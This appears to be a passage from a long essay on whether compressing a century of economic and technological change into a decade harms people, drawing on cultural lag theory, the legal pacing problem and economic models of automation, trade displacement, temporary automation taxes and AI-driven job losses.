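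Another objection is that an unfamiliar transition may be a good one. Bostrom and Ord imagine a tribe of *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans, debating whether to become as intelligent as modern people. Its members could not have foreseen literature, music or humour. Bostrom and Ord argue that uncertainty counts against a change only if the expected losses exceed the expected gains. Gradualists should accept this, because they need to claim only that someone who wants the poor country to reach China's income has not yet agreed to whatever happens in the seventh year. That person may also have no reliable way to estimate the losses and gains that Bostrom and Ord want to compare.

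Asking people afterwards whether the change was worth it may not settle the question, because the change may have altered the standards they judge by. *Enhancement and the conservative bias* (Davies, 2017) examines the philosopher Nicholas Agar's fear that radical enhancement would cut people off from what they now value, even if it gave them better things to value instead. Davies found reasons to doubt that enhanced minds or longer lives would change people's outlook so severely. Income growth alters people less directly than such enhancements would, so changed standards are probably a minor problem for the example country.

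People who agree on the size of a loss can disagree about whether anyone owes the loser anything. A critic could therefore be right that lost jobs and broken plans are ordinary losses, which people already know to be bad, and still be wrong that all that remains is to measure them and compensate the losers. Suppose a young man in the example country spends three years training to read X-rays, and within a year of his graduation hospitals buy software that does it better. Everyone agrees that he has lost his fees and three years of wages, but they may disagree about what the government owes him.

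The theories Brown surveys give conflicting answers. Jeremy Bentham, the eighteenth-century founder of utilitarianism, thought expectations deserve protection mainly when the law has created them. The law gave the young man a qualification but not a job. But Bentham also wanted lawmakers to spare people the pain of disappointment, so the young man might have a claim if hospitals had always hired every graduate. Allen Buchanan interpreted John Rawls as tying legitimate expectations to just institutions, though Brown doubts Rawls would have accepted this reading. On Buchanan's reading, the young man could lose his claim overnight if the software revealed a better way to help the worst-off patients.

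Brown's own answer depends on who created the expectation. If the health ministry told students that it would need them, it has at least some obligation to the young man. Brown had argued earlier, in *Justifying compensation for frustrated legitimate expectations* (2011), that fairness makes public bodies liable in such cases. A classmate who relied on a newspaper's forecast would have no such claim, despite losing just as much.

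Persad (2015), in *On H. M. Oliver's "Established Expectations and American Economic Policies"*, warned that protecting expectations can hurt people who have not formed any. Governments have protected pensions, for example, while cutting spending on children. Compensation for the young man might come out of his younger sister's school budget, and Persad would give priority to vulnerable people like her. Green (2019), in *Who should get what when governments change the rules*, rejected both full compensation and no compensation, and argued that people should have the time and abilities they need to adapt. This is the most practical answer, but it could fail under compressed progress. If the young man retrains for two years and software surpasses him at his new skill too, another course will not help him much.

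Fast change did not create these disagreements. Persad was responding to an article from 1940, and Green's main example is the coal industry's losses from climate laws. More time does not guarantee an answer either. Meyer and Sanklecha (2011) could still argue, after decades of warnings about greenhouse gases, that people's expectation of continuing to emit might, on certain assumptions, meet some of the conditions for legitimacy. Slow change lets a society avoid the question, because few people at a time are in the young man's position, and relatives, employers and small public schemes can help them case by case. If a whole graduating class is in that position every year, the government has to choose a rule before people agree on one.

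## Which parts of society cannot speed up with technology?

A government that must choose a rule before people agree on one can speed up only some of the work. Its officials can draft a pension law in a weekend, but it takes decades to find out whether the pension will last through a whole retirement. MacAskill and Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, call this general problem "asymmetric acceleration". When technology speeds up and human thought, learning and institutions do not, the effect is the same as if people and institutions had slowed down.

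### A century in ten years

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect a century of progress in a decade. To illustrate that pace, they imagine the developments of 1925 to 2025 arriving in the ten years after 1925. In this scenario, the first people walk on the Moon in mid-1929. The Second World War begins and ends within about seven months, and thirty former colonies become independent states within a year. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war, lasts 31 hours instead of thirteen days. President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer a Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a decision made within twenty-four hours would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks."

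If people sped up along with everything else, the same events would just happen faster. So MacAskill and Moorhouse offered a second picture, in which the century still takes a hundred years but people are awake for only 1 hour and 40 minutes a day. New inventions arrive at the usual rate, and everyone has a tenth of the usual time to understand them.

Both pictures exaggerate a little. Kennedy's deadline depended on how quickly Soviet crews could ready the missiles and how soon Soviet ships would reach Cuba. If the crews had worked ten times faster, he would have had far less time, but ten times as much progress in medicine would not have changed his deadline. Fast progress leaves less time for a decision when the technology sets the deadline, or when too many decisions arrive at once for people to give each one enough attention. People in a compressed decade would still have whole days to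 work in, so they could drop less urgent business to deal with the new questions.

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that faster progress would bring distinctive problems, largely because human decisions would not keep pace, but they do not claim it would be worse than the usual kind. MacAskill went further in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, saying that he expected the pace to be too fast. He thought growth of about 10% a year, the rate in the slow version of the example country, sounded good, partly because China has already experienced it.

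### How long things take

Many of the ways people learn, argue and decide usually take a certain amount of time, and some would barely fit into a ten-year transition.

| Process | Usual length | How much fits into ten years |
|---|---|---|
| School, from age 5 to 18 | 13 years | About three-quarters of one child's schooling |
| A term in the US House of Representatives | 2 years | Five terms |
| A US federal civil case that reaches trial | Roughly 2 to 3 years | Three to five cases, one after another |
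| The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea | 9 years to negotiate, 12 more to take effect | The negotiation |
| A trial of how diet affects lifespan | 70 years | A seventh of the trial |
| The gap between parents and children | 25 to 30 years | About a third of a generation |

MacAskill gives the example of a diet trial in the 80,000 Hours interview. To learn how diet in youth affects lifespan, researchers have to wait for the participants to grow old. They could report sooner by measuring blood pressure instead, but they would be assuming that it predicts lifespan on the new diet as it did on the old ones.

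School takes less time than that, but it still ties a country to its past. A student who leaves school in the tenth year of the boom started three years before it, with teachers trained for a country where people earned $2,000 a year. Most other workers that year finished school before the boom.

A legislative term is different, because a parliament can pass a law on any day of the term. The length of the term matters more for voters, who have to wait until the next election to dismiss a government whose policies have failed. With elections every five years, income would multiply by 2.5 between elections in the fast country and by 1.6 in the slow one. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed MacAskill, asked whether Congress could sit 24 hours a day, with members working in shifts. MacAskill doubted that this would give legislators anything close to the time they needed, and agreed that getting Congress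 to adopt the plan would be slow too.

Generational turnover limits moral change only if people keep the views they grew up with. If people can vote from 18 to 78, about a sixth of the electorate is replaced each decade in a stable population. But people also change their minds. American opinion on same-sex marriage went from clear opposition to clear support in about twenty years, too quickly for the deaths of older voters to fully explain the shift.

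### Fifteen days' notice

MacAskill and Moorhouse use a meeting about a vaccine as an example of a rigid schedule. In November 2020, Pfizer and BioNTech announced that their COVID vaccine had succeeded in its final trial, but almost a month passed before outside experts met to advise the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) on whether to authorise it. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that one reason may have been a rule requiring the FDA to announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead. More than 2,000 Americans a day were dying of COVID at the time. An earlier meeting would have saved only some of them, because the first doses were scarce and took weeks to give protection.

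The rule can explain only about half of the delay, and FDA staff were checking the trial data in the meantime. The notice also gives outsiders the time they need to read the evidence before they can object to it. But a short wait like this matters much more when everything around it speeds up.

Suppose that developing and approving the vaccine took 270 days, and that for 15 of those days everyone was waiting for the meeting. If scientists and regulators did everything else ten times faster, the other 255 days would shrink to about 26. The whole process would then take about 41 days, which is less than seven times faster, and the notice period's share of the total would grow from 6% to 37%. Even if all the other work took no time, the process would be only 18 times faster. Computer engineers call this limit Amdahl's law. A government can escape it by changing the notice rule, but it can't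 change the length of childhood.

### A simple model of the gap

The following model illustrates how the gap between technology and institutions might depend on speed. Its units and its rate of adjustment are invented. Suppose that technology changes by 100 units at a steady rate of *r* units a year, and that institutions have to change by the same amount to suit it. Institutions close the gap, *G*, at a rate proportional to its size:

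*dG/dt = r − G/τ*

The time constant, *τ*, measures how slowly they adjust. If it is ten years, institutions change at a yearly rate equal to a tenth of the current gap. Starting from no gap, the size of the gap after *t* years is

*G(t) = r × τ × (1 − e^(−t/τ))*

If the 100 units of change arrive over 100 years, the final gap is about 10 units. If they arrive over ten years, it is about 63, and over five years, about 79. After the ten-year change ends, institutions need another eighteen years to reduce the gap from 63 to 10.

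In the model, the gap summed over every year until it closes is 1,000 unit-years, however fast the change is. A slow change keeps a small gap open for a century, while a fast one opens a large gap for a few decades. If harm is proportional to the gap, a fast change therefore does no more harm in total, and its benefits come sooner. The argument for gradual change depends on large gaps being disproportionately harmful. That may be true of courts. Slightly outdated courts annoy people, but people may stop signing contracts if the courts can't enforce them at all. If harm rises with the square of the gap, the ten-year change does about four times as much harm as the hundred-year change.

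The model leaves out a great deal. It uses one time constant for courts, schools and families, which adjust at very different speeds. It also assumes that people reform institutions faster when the need is greater. With a gap of 63, institutions would change by more than six units a year, over six times their pace in the slow century. If they could change by at most two units a year, the gap would reach about 82 by year ten and take another 31 years to fall to 20. On the other hand, people can prepare for a change they see coming. Slow institutions can also hold back the technology itself, as when a hospital waits for liability rules before buying new software. This keeps the gap small but delays any benefit to patients.

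The model's most doubtful assumption is that there is a known state for institutions to catch up with. Measuring how far a country's customs lag behind its income requires some idea of which customs would suit that income.

### Cultural lag

In 1922, the American sociologist William Fielding Ogburn distinguished "material culture", such as machines and houses, from the laws and customs through which people adjust to it. He thought that material culture usually changed first, and he called the delay before the adjustment "cultural lag". According to the Society for the History of Technology's *William Fielding Ogburn*, he expected new lags to appear as people eliminated old ones, because technology would keep changing. He thought that these lags might cause a revolution if enough of them piled up.

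Ogburn's most detailed case was compensation for injured workers in the United States. He estimated that industrial accidents became common enough to justify compensation laws sometime between 1850 and 1870, but most industrial states did not pass them until around 1915. Before then, an injured worker usually had to sue. The employer could escape liability by showing that the worker had been careless, that a fellow worker had caused the accident, or that the danger was an ordinary part of the job. In one New York study of 902 accidents, 44% of the victims received nothing, not even medical expenses.

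This is good evidence that institutions can lag for a long time, but it does not show that they have a natural speed. Germany passed a compensation law in the 1880s, roughly thirty years before most American states, although its factories had similar machines. Once American states began to act, the number with laws in force rose quickly, from five at the beginning of 1912 to 40 by 1920. The law had also changed along with technology earlier, but in the employers' favour. Judges developed the employers' defences in cases from 1837 and 1841, when industry was still young.

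The theory was popular from the 1920s to the 1950s. *Theoretical inertia in American sociology* recounts that many intellectuals kept using it even though critics attacked it as subjective. In *Cultural Lag Does Not Exist*, Osborne objects that Ogburn assumed the parts of a culture ought to fit together and that change is progress. He also objects that Ogburn measured lags poorly and chose his cases selectively. Ogburn's starting date of 1870 for the lag in accident laws illustrates the measurement problem. He had no accident figures for that year, so he applied the rates of the 1910s to the 1870 workforce and judged the result large enough to warrant compensation. A starting date of 1890 would have made the lag half as long.

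The worry about speed depends only on the claim that incomes and machines can change faster than courts and customs. This claim is weaker than Ogburn's, and it can be true even if the parts of a culture never fitted together very well.

### Social acceleration

The German sociologist Hartmut Rosa has a broader theory in which speeding up is a permanent feature of modern life. Rosa, Dörre and Lessenich (2017), in *Appropriation, Activation and Acceleration*, distinguish faster technology, faster social change and a faster pace of life, meaning more events packed into each day. Faster technology may not give people more free time. For example, an email takes less time to write than a letter, but people write far more emails than they did letters.

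Rosa and colleagues also describe how social change that once took generations came to happen within a single lifetime. In the example country, a man might once have done the same job as his father, and his son a different one. During the boom, his granddaughter may have to change occupation several times. Rosa argues that past experience reliably predicts the future for a shorter and shorter period. This is close to the main worry about the transitional world, that conditions stop being familiar sooner than they used to.

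The trouble arises because some parts of society can speed up more than others, as Rosa (2012) describes in *Social time and the problem of desynchronization*. Financial markets move faster than the production of goods, people use natural resources faster than nature replaces them, and the pace of life exceeds what individuals can bear. Technology and the economy also change too fast for democratic decisions. Rosa and colleagues suggest that democracy has its own pace, which people may not be able to increase at all. In Zantvoort's account of the theory, people stop feeling that they direct events and start to "surf" them.

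The theory is better developed than the evidence for it. Rosa and colleagues interpret the rise of burnout and depression as a reaction to acceleration, but some of that increase may come from doctors and patients recognising these conditions more readily. Critics have also accused Rosa of paternalism, a charge that *Hartmut Rosa's Critical Theory of Resonance versus Acceleration* tries to answer. Someone who enjoys a fast life may reasonably resent being told it is a form of alienation. Rosa and colleagues also write that refusing growth on principle would be "sheer madness" while so many people in the Global South lack basic goods.

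### The pacing problem

Lawyers call a narrower version of this idea the pacing problem. Technology Liberation Front's *Three Short Responses to the Pacing Problem* (2018) quotes Larry Downes's statement that "technology changes exponentially, but social, economic, and legal systems change incrementally." Marchant, Allenby and Herkert (2011) collected essays on the problem and possible remedies, such as laws that expire unless legislators renew them, in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight*. Marchant's own chapter argues that the gap was growing both because technology was speeding up and because legislatures, agencies and courts had become slower in recent decades. In one of his examples, an American air pollution law, Congress required regulators to update the ozone standard periodically but wrote the deadlines for meeting it as if the standard would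 never change.

In the book's foreword, Peter French argues that inherited moral theories can't keep up with technology either. A utilitarian has to know how many people a new technology will affect and how, and usually nobody does. But this is ignorance of facts, which would disappear once the effects were clear. It gives little support to the claim that people lack settled judgments about the transitional world, because a question can be unsettled even when everyone knows the facts.

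*Does Technology Drive Law?* (Jones, 2017) rejects the idea that technology advances and the law tries to catch up. If an invention's features forced legal change, the same invention would lead to the same sequence of legal events wherever people adopted it. Jones compared the printing press, cameras, computers and drones across times and places and found a much messier history, shaped by politics and culture. The thirty-year difference between Germany and the United States over accident laws fits this view. In *Ryan Calo Wants to Change the Relationship Between Law and Technology*, the legal scholar likewise told Tech Policy Press that technology confuses lawmakers by seeming inevitable when it is not.

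Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, accepts that making new rules is slow but denies that new technology usually needs them. Swindling a pensioner with a faked video is fraud, just as it would be with a forged letter. Dickinson would let courts apply the general law of fraud, contracts and injuries to new cases. Much of this law consists of broad standards rather than precise rules. When cars improve, a government may have to rewrite a speed limit, but not a duty to drive at a reasonable speed. For law of this kind, the time constant in the lag model could be close to zero.

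Ogburn's injured workers are a serious problem for this argument, because they lived under the kind of general, judge-made law that Dickinson recommends. Dickinson's main case study also gives some reason to doubt courts. In the 1980s, Congress made it a crime to exceed one's authorised access to a computer. For decades, appeals courts disagreed about whether this covered people who misused information they were allowed to see. In 2021, the Supreme Court decided by six votes to three that it did not, in the case of a police officer who had looked up a licence plate for personal reasons. Dickinson uses the story to show that laws about a particular technology age badly. It does show this, but it also shows that judges can take decades to settle one question.

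Broad standards have a further weakness when change is very fast. A judge deciding whether a hospital took reasonable care with new diagnostic software will look at what other careful hospitals do. In the software's second year there may be no common practice yet, and by the time one has formed, hospitals may be using something else.

### Fast action in emergencies

Institutions can move much faster than these histories suggest. In March 1933, with banks closing across the United States, Congress passed the Emergency Banking Act on the day it received the bill. In March 2020, the British Parliament passed the Coronavirus Act in less than a week, and set most of its temporary powers to expire after two years. Treaties can be quick too. In 1987, two years after scientists reported the ozone hole over Antarctica, governments agreed the Montreal Protocol, which limits chemicals that destroy the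 ozone layer. It took effect in 1989. The Law of the Sea took ten times as long from the start of negotiations to taking effect, largely because governments disagreed about who should own what.

In each of these emergencies, most people already agreed on what they wanted to prevent, whether bank failures, deaths from disease or the loss of the ozone layer. Governments have familiar remedies for these known harms. The pandemic also raised questions on which people had not agreed, such as how much schooling children should lose to protect the old. Governments had to answer those quickly too, but they gave different answers, and people were still arguing about them years after the schools reopened.

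The example country's parliament could likewise pass a generous state pension in a week. Families would still need some years with it to work out what they thought the woman with the large salary owed her parents, and by then her income might have doubled again.

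## What does fast adjustment cost workers?

A worker whose job has lost its value earns less right away, whereas a family can put off deciding what a newly rich daughter owes her parents. Lost income is a familiar harm, so it is easier to measure than an unsettled question. The enclosure example used an invented figure of 500 workers a year for how many the towns could take on. Economists who study automation and trade have estimated how quickly real workers leave declining jobs, and the rates are very low.

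### How slowly people leave declining jobs

*Optimal Gradualism* (Lehr and Restrepo, 2024) asks whether governments should slow down changes that benefit everyone in the end. In its model, work takes place on "islands", each representing one kind of job, such as welding or data entry. At first every island pays the same wage. Then a technology arrives that can do the work on some of the islands, and its cost falls each year. Employers there won't pay a person more than the technology costs, so wages fall with its price. Wages on the other islands rise because the economy as a whole has become more productive.

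Workers on the disrupted islands can't all leave at once, because it takes time to find other work or learn to do it. The model gives each of them the same chance of moving every year, *α*. After *t* years, the share who have not moved is

*P(t) = e^(−αt)*

Eventually everyone has moved and earns more than before the technology arrived. The end state is therefore good by construction, and any harm comes from the time people take to reach it.

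Lehr and Restrepo estimated *α* indirectly, from workers' pay. For automation, they used a 2016 study by Guido Matias Cortes, based on a survey that has followed American families for decades. After 1985, pay in routine jobs, such as clerical and production work, fell by 22 to 30% relative to pay in other jobs. By 2007, the pay of people who had held routine jobs in 1985 had grown 16% less than that of similar workers. These people bore about 70% of the fall in routine pay. They would have borne very little of it if most had moved quickly to other occupations, and an exit rate of 2.7% a year reproduces the 70% figure.

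The estimate for trade is lower still. David Autor and colleagues (2014) used Social Security records to follow Americans whose industries faced growing competition from Chinese imports. Between 1992 and 2007, the average worker in these industries earned half a year's pay less in total than workers whose industries faced no such competition. Lehr and Restrepo matched this loss with an exit rate of 1.8% a year. A similar exercise for Colombia, which opened its markets in 1990, gave 3%.

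As an illustration, these rates imply the following shares of workers still in the disrupted jobs after different lengths of time.

| Disruption | Exit rate per year | After 3 years | After 10 years | After 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automation of routine jobs, US | 2.7% | 92% | 76% | 44% |
| Chinese imports, US | 1.8% | 95% | 84% | 58% |
| Tariff cuts, Colombia | 3% | 91% | 74% | 41% |

If automation takes thirty years, more than half of the people in routine jobs have moved out of them by the time it is complete, but if it takes three years, almost everyone is still in those jobs when it reaches them.

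Retirement also helps. Lehr and Restrepo assumed that 2% of workers retire each year and that the young people who replace them start in jobs the technology has not disrupted. With retirements included, about 87% of the original workers remain after three years and 24% after thirty.

The same rates give a rough estimate of lost pay. Suppose that pay in the disrupted jobs falls steadily until it is 30% below pay elsewhere, and then stays there. Over the rest of their careers, the original workers lose an average of 3.4 years' pay if the fall takes thirty years, 5.1 if it takes ten, and 6.0 if it takes three. Making the change ten times faster raises the loss by only about three-quarters. Most of the increase comes from shortening the fall from thirty years to ten. Shortening it further adds less, because most of the original workers are still in the jobs when a ten-year fall ends. The estimate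 doesn't account for how little time people have to save before their pay falls in a three-year change.

How far these numbers apply to AI depends on how long the change takes. A paper from the Carnegie Endowment calls people "alarmed" if they expect AI to replace a large part of white-collar work over roughly the next decade. It counts Narayanan and Kapoor among the "patient". In the illustration, 63% of the original workers would still be in their jobs at the end of a ten-year change, even after retirements.

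The exit rates are open to doubt, because Lehr and Restrepo inferred them from pay rather than by counting people who changed jobs. In the model, a welder who becomes a lorry driver immediately earns the same as every other driver, but a real welder may lose years of accumulated skill and start near the bottom of the pay scale. If many people moved but took large pay cuts, the true exit rate would be higher than 2.7%, and part of the loss would come from wasted skills. More time would do less to reduce that part of the loss, except by letting more people retire before they had to move.

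### Temporary taxes and a slower reform

If slow exits cause the harm, a government might help by making the technology more expensive for a while. Lehr and Restrepo worked out how large such a tax should be. Leaving aside its effect on wages in other jobs, their formula amounts to

*tax rate = (ℓ × w ÷ m) × n × s*

Here *ℓ* is the number of people still in the disrupted jobs, *w* is their wage and *m* is total spending on the technology. The value *n* measures how much more an extra dollar is worth to these workers than to the average person. If it is worth 20% more, *n* is 0.2. The value *s* measures how strongly the technology pushes down their wages. If using 10% more of it lowers wages by 2%, *s* is 0.2.

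If the workers' total pay is twice what firms spend on the technology, the best tax is 2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 8%. Suppose that some years later half the workers have left and spending on the technology has doubled. If nothing else has changed, the best tax is now 2%. It keeps falling towards zero, because a tax that protects welders' wages has little benefit once few welders remain.

Lehr and Restrepo calculated a tax of 7.5 to 10% on the automation of routine jobs between 1985 and 1995, which would then decline. The tax on Chinese imports was 5 to 10% between 1991 and 2000. Some versions of the model gave starting rates of up to about 16%, depending on how well workers could borrow or share risks. Without a tax, automation made workers in the disrupted jobs 1 to 3% worse off over their lifetimes and everyone else about 8% better off. The tax turned the loss into a gain of up to 1%. It did less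 for workers who competed with Chinese imports, who made up only 1.6% of the workforce. They lost 9.5 to 12% without it and a little under 9% with it.

When workers in the model can save, the best policy is to keep the technology out almost completely for four or five years and then let it in gradually. Lehr and Restrepo point out that this has the same effect as announcing the technology in advance and promising to deploy it later. Workers use the delay to save and look for other jobs, so a few years' notice has some value even if the change is no slower.

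Direct payments to the people who lose out would be better than a tax, because they would not discourage anyone from using a useful machine. With such payments, the best tax in the model is zero. But governments have trouble distinguishing people who lost a job to technology or trade from those who lost one for another reason. The United States has a programme for workers displaced by trade, and Autor and colleagues estimated that its payments rose by less than one cent for every dollar of income that workers lost.

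Colombia's reform is the clearest example of a government that Lehr and Restrepo thought moved too fast. Import tariffs, including surcharges and other barriers, were about 75% before 1990. By 1992, President César Gaviria's government had cut them to about 25% for most manufactured goods. Imports rose from 10% of national output in 1989 to 15% in 1993, and pay fell in the industries that lost protection.

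In the model, the best policy still cut tariffs sharply at the start, but by 2000 it had made only about three quarters of the reform's total cut. The speed Colombia chose would have been right only if 20% of the affected workers could change industries each year, nearly seven times the estimated rate. At 20%, almost half would have moved within three years.

The affected workers lost 10 to 12%, and the slower reform would have reduced that by one or two percentage points. Everyone else would have given up 0.1 to 0.2%. Because the affected workers were only 3.4% of the workforce, their gain averages at most 0.07% across all workers, which is less than everyone else would have lost. The slower reform is better in the model only on the premise that money is worth more to people who have just become poorer. Someone who rejects that premise, or thinks the difference is small, could reasonably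 prefer what Colombia did.

Gaviria's government originally planned to go slowly. It changed course because it feared that firms would not believe in a gradual reform and so would not prepare for it, and that opponents might stop it halfway. Lehr and Restrepo describe these fears but don't include them in the model, which assumes that a government can commit to a thirty-year schedule. If the gradual reform had a substantial chance of stalling, the fast version might have been the better choice even for someone who cared a lot about the losers.

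### Why a tax differs from slower progress

In Lehr and Restrepo's model, faster technological progress always improves overall welfare when the best taxes are in place. Even with no taxes, halving the actual speed of change in their simulations lowered overall welfare, by 0.42% for automation and by 0.05% for Chinese imports.

Suppose a machine can do a day's data entry for $80. A 10% tax raises the price to $88, and since wages in these jobs follow the cost of the machine, a data-entry clerk now earns $88 a day too. The firm pays $8 more to use the machine, but the government receives that $8 and can share it out. Now suppose there is no tax, but slower progress has left the machine costing $88. The clerk earns the same $88, but nobody receives the machine's extra $8 to share out, because it is spent on electricity, parts and labour that a better machine would have saved.

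The tax leads some firms to keep a clerk when the machine would have saved them money. If the tax is small, little is lost, because the machine would have saved those firms very little. Slower progress, by contrast, makes every use of the machine more expensive from the first day. In slides for a talk, Lehr and Restrepo advise taxing the technology instead of slowing its progress.

Faster progress helps when taxes are right, because a government that wanted the effects of slower progress could always produce them with a tax and keep the revenue. A better machine therefore only adds to the government's options. This proof holds at any speed of change, provided the government sets the right tax in time. If a legislature needs two years to pass the tax, most of the damage from a three-year change will already have happened.

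A tax on AI would also be hard to target. The best rate in the model varies by occupation. In 1996, it was 4.5% for technology that replaced clerks and 6.1% for technology that replaced production workers. A hospital may use the same AI system to replace a typist and to help a nurse, and a tax on the system would discourage both uses.

Lehr and Restrepo found that without taxes or other government action, faster progress can either raise or lower welfare. It is more likely to help if workers move quickly, if the losers don't fall far behind everyone else, and if the technology improves slowly at first. Routine automation took about twenty years in the simulation, and the slower version took longer. Squeezing twenty years of automation into three would make at least the last two conditions harder to meet. The American results are good evidence against slowing a change that already takes decades,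 but weak evidence on whether to slow one that takes three years.

### When firms automate too early

Lehr and Restrepo's tax helps some workers but leaves others slightly worse off, so a government would have to care about inequality to want it. *Inefficient Automation* (Beraja and Zorzi, 2024) gives a reason to slow automation that applies even if the government is indifferent to inequality.

The argument starts with a worker whose pay drops when a machine takes over part of the job. The worker expects to earn more again in a few years, after retraining or changing occupations, and would like to borrow against that future income to pay the rent now, but banks are reluctant to lend to people between jobs. An extra dollar this year is therefore worth much more to the worker than an extra dollar in ten years, by a wider margin than market interest rates would imply.

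Firms use market interest rates to decide when to automate. They don't consider that automating now pushes down workers' pay just when those workers can't borrow. If firms waited a little, displaced workers would gain more than firms and other workers would lose. Beraja and Zorzi proved that a government could, in principle, make displaced workers better off and nobody worse off by combining a tax with labour-market programmes.

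The estimates for the United States are fairly modest. Half of the automation takes place within 16 years without a tax and within 22 years with the best tax. That tax starts at about 5%, rises to 7% over a decade and falls to roughly zero by year 25. Unlike the ideal combination, the simulated tax leaves some people slightly worse off. Workers in automated occupations gain 0.80%, while other workers lose 0.19% and later generations lose 0.08%. Society as a whole gains 0.20%.

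The size of the benefit depends heavily on the details of the model. In an October 2022 draft, Beraja and Zorzi estimated the overall gain at about 4%, twenty times the published figure of 0.20%. Some delay is beneficial in both versions, but the published gain is so small that a badly set tax could easily erase it.

The argument also depends on the government having no good way to get money to people while they are short of it. Beraja and Zorzi considered extra payments to workers who take lower-paid jobs. These would have to be worth about $20,000 to the average displaced worker to help as much as the tax, and the total would far exceed the American budget for such schemes. Compressed progress might change this comparison, because a government whose economy grew by 10% or more a year could afford much larger payments, though it would need to make more of them at once.

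### Models of an AI transition

In Lehr and Restrepo's model, a worker's chance of finding another job doesn't depend on how many others are looking. Lehr and Restrepo thought that crowding might be an important reason to make change gradual, because retraining many people at once could be harder, but they did not study it.

Levy Yeyati (2026), in *Too Fast to Adjust*, built a model of AI around this problem. A fixed share of jobs, *ī*, will eventually go to AI, however quickly firms adopt it. Adoption follows an S-shaped curve, slow at first, then fast, then slow again, and a number *κ* sets its speed. Job losses peak in the middle of the curve, when the share of the workforce losing jobs each year is

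*peak rate = ī × κ ÷ 4*

Suppose AI eventually takes over 40% of jobs. If going from a tenth of those jobs to nine-tenths takes about 22 years, *κ* is 0.2 and job losses peak at 2% of the workforce a year. If it takes about four and a half years, *κ* is 1 and the peak is 10% a year. The same number of people lose their jobs in both cases, but retraining centres and employers that could cope with 2% a year may be unable to handle 10%.

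In the model, people who face long queues and low wages give up looking for work and never return. Fast adoption therefore leaves more people out of the labour force permanently, even though AI ends up doing the same jobs at either speed. Those who stay may eventually earn more because there are fewer of them, so average wages could make a harmful transition look successful. Levy Yeyati concluded that firms adopt AI faster than is best for society because they don't bear the harm from the longer queues their layoffs cause. Better retraining raises the best speed of adoption, so it can substitute for delay.

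Several assumptions push the model towards this conclusion. It assumes that people who stop looking for work never return, though some do when wages improve. The main version also leaves out the higher pay that a more productive economy would offer retrained workers, and Levy Yeyati acknowledged that this overstates the case for intervention. The model shows how speed alone could do permanent damage, but it does not estimate how many people a real AI transition would affect.

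Faster change may even help the average worker. In *The Labor Market Consequences of Rapid Sectoral Shifts*, Grigsby and Zorzi (2026) modelled the move away from fossil fuels, in which one part of the economy shrinks while another grows. Finishing in 2050 instead of 2060 reduced average losses and left more workers better off, but it made the heaviest losses a fifth larger. Whether the faster transition is better depends on how much a government cares about the worst-off workers, or how well it can compensate them.

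Other models cover spending as well as jobs. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) argues that firms automate too much when displaced workers recover only part of their lost income, as they have in past episodes. Retraining and wage insurance would reduce the excess automation as well as help the workers. In *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026), the speed of adoption is a critical variable. Slow adoption gives institutions time to absorb job losses, but fast adoption with weak redistribution could cause an economic contraction.

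Forecasts of the size of the shock vary widely. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, describes three possible paths to 2030. In the modest one, AI raises unemployment by a tenth of a percentage point. In the extreme one, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work, the economy grows by 15% a year, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. Pay in that scenario is 11.5% lower in cognitive jobs than it would have been without AI, and 34% higher in other jobs, such as construction.

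The extreme scenario probably understates what displaced workers would lose. In the model, an office worker who becomes an electrician immediately earns an electrician's full wage, and the model leaves out the further job losses that would follow if unemployed people spent less. But the one-in-five figure is not an estimate of the harm from speed alone, because the scenarios differ in how much work AI can do as well as in how quickly it spreads. Even if the extreme scenario were spread over more years, AI would still do half of all cognitive work.

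Wang and Wong's model in *Artificial Intelligence and Technological Unemployment* (2026), fitted to American data, implies that AI will triple productivity and reduce employment by 23%, with half of the loss in the first five years. If employment stays lower even after everyone has had time to adjust, part of the loss comes from the end state rather than the speed of change, and a slower transition would only postpone that part.

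### Amodei on speed and breadth

Amodei separated these two problems in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He expected the speed of change to be painful but did not rule out a recovery. His other reasons for expecting AI to differ from earlier technologies are more about its abilities. It covers a very wide range of mental work, it may put people with less intellectual ability at a particular disadvantage, and developers quickly fix weaknesses that would otherwise leave work for people.

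The breadth of AI's abilities would matter to workers even if AI arrived slowly. Amodei observed that entry-level jobs in finance, consulting and law require similar general skills. If a technology disrupted only finance, a graduate could become a consultant instead, but AI may disrupt all three together. In Lehr and Restrepo's model, this would mean that the nearest islands were disrupted too, so fewer workers would leave each year and those who did would have to go further. AI might also be good at whatever new jobs the economy created. The model doesn't allow for this, because its workers always have a better island to move to.

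Amodei compared AI with the decline of farming. About 250 years ago, 90% of Americans lived on farms, and now the figure is in the low single digits. If it is 2%, the share fell by an average of 1.5% a year. Retirement alone, at the 2% a year that Lehr and Restrepo assumed, could have caused that decline without any farmer leaving mid-career. The decline was uneven and many farmers did have to leave, but much of the adjustment could happen through children taking different work from their parents. If a change took ten years, most of the adjustment would fall on people who already had jobs.

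Amodei described his remedies as ways "to buy time." Besides taxation and better data, he wanted AI companies to steer their customers towards doing more with the same staff, and employers to look for new roles for people before considering layoffs. These measures would slow the loss of jobs without slowing the technology, much as Lehr and Restrepo's tax does. They would be enough if speed were the only problem, but if AI eventually does everything people can do, as Amodei expects, people will also need income from something other than work.

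### Employment so far

By the middle of 2026, AI had not caused widespread job losses in the United States. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) studied payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month at firms that use the payroll company ADP. Employment at these firms grew by about 6% between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, and by about 4% even in the fifth of jobs most exposed to AI.

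Among people aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11% in the two fifths of jobs most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the other three fifths. Employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest, and this gap had grown from 15% in July 2025. Older workers showed no comparable gap. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to replace tasks, while employment held steady or grew where they mostly use it to assist their work.

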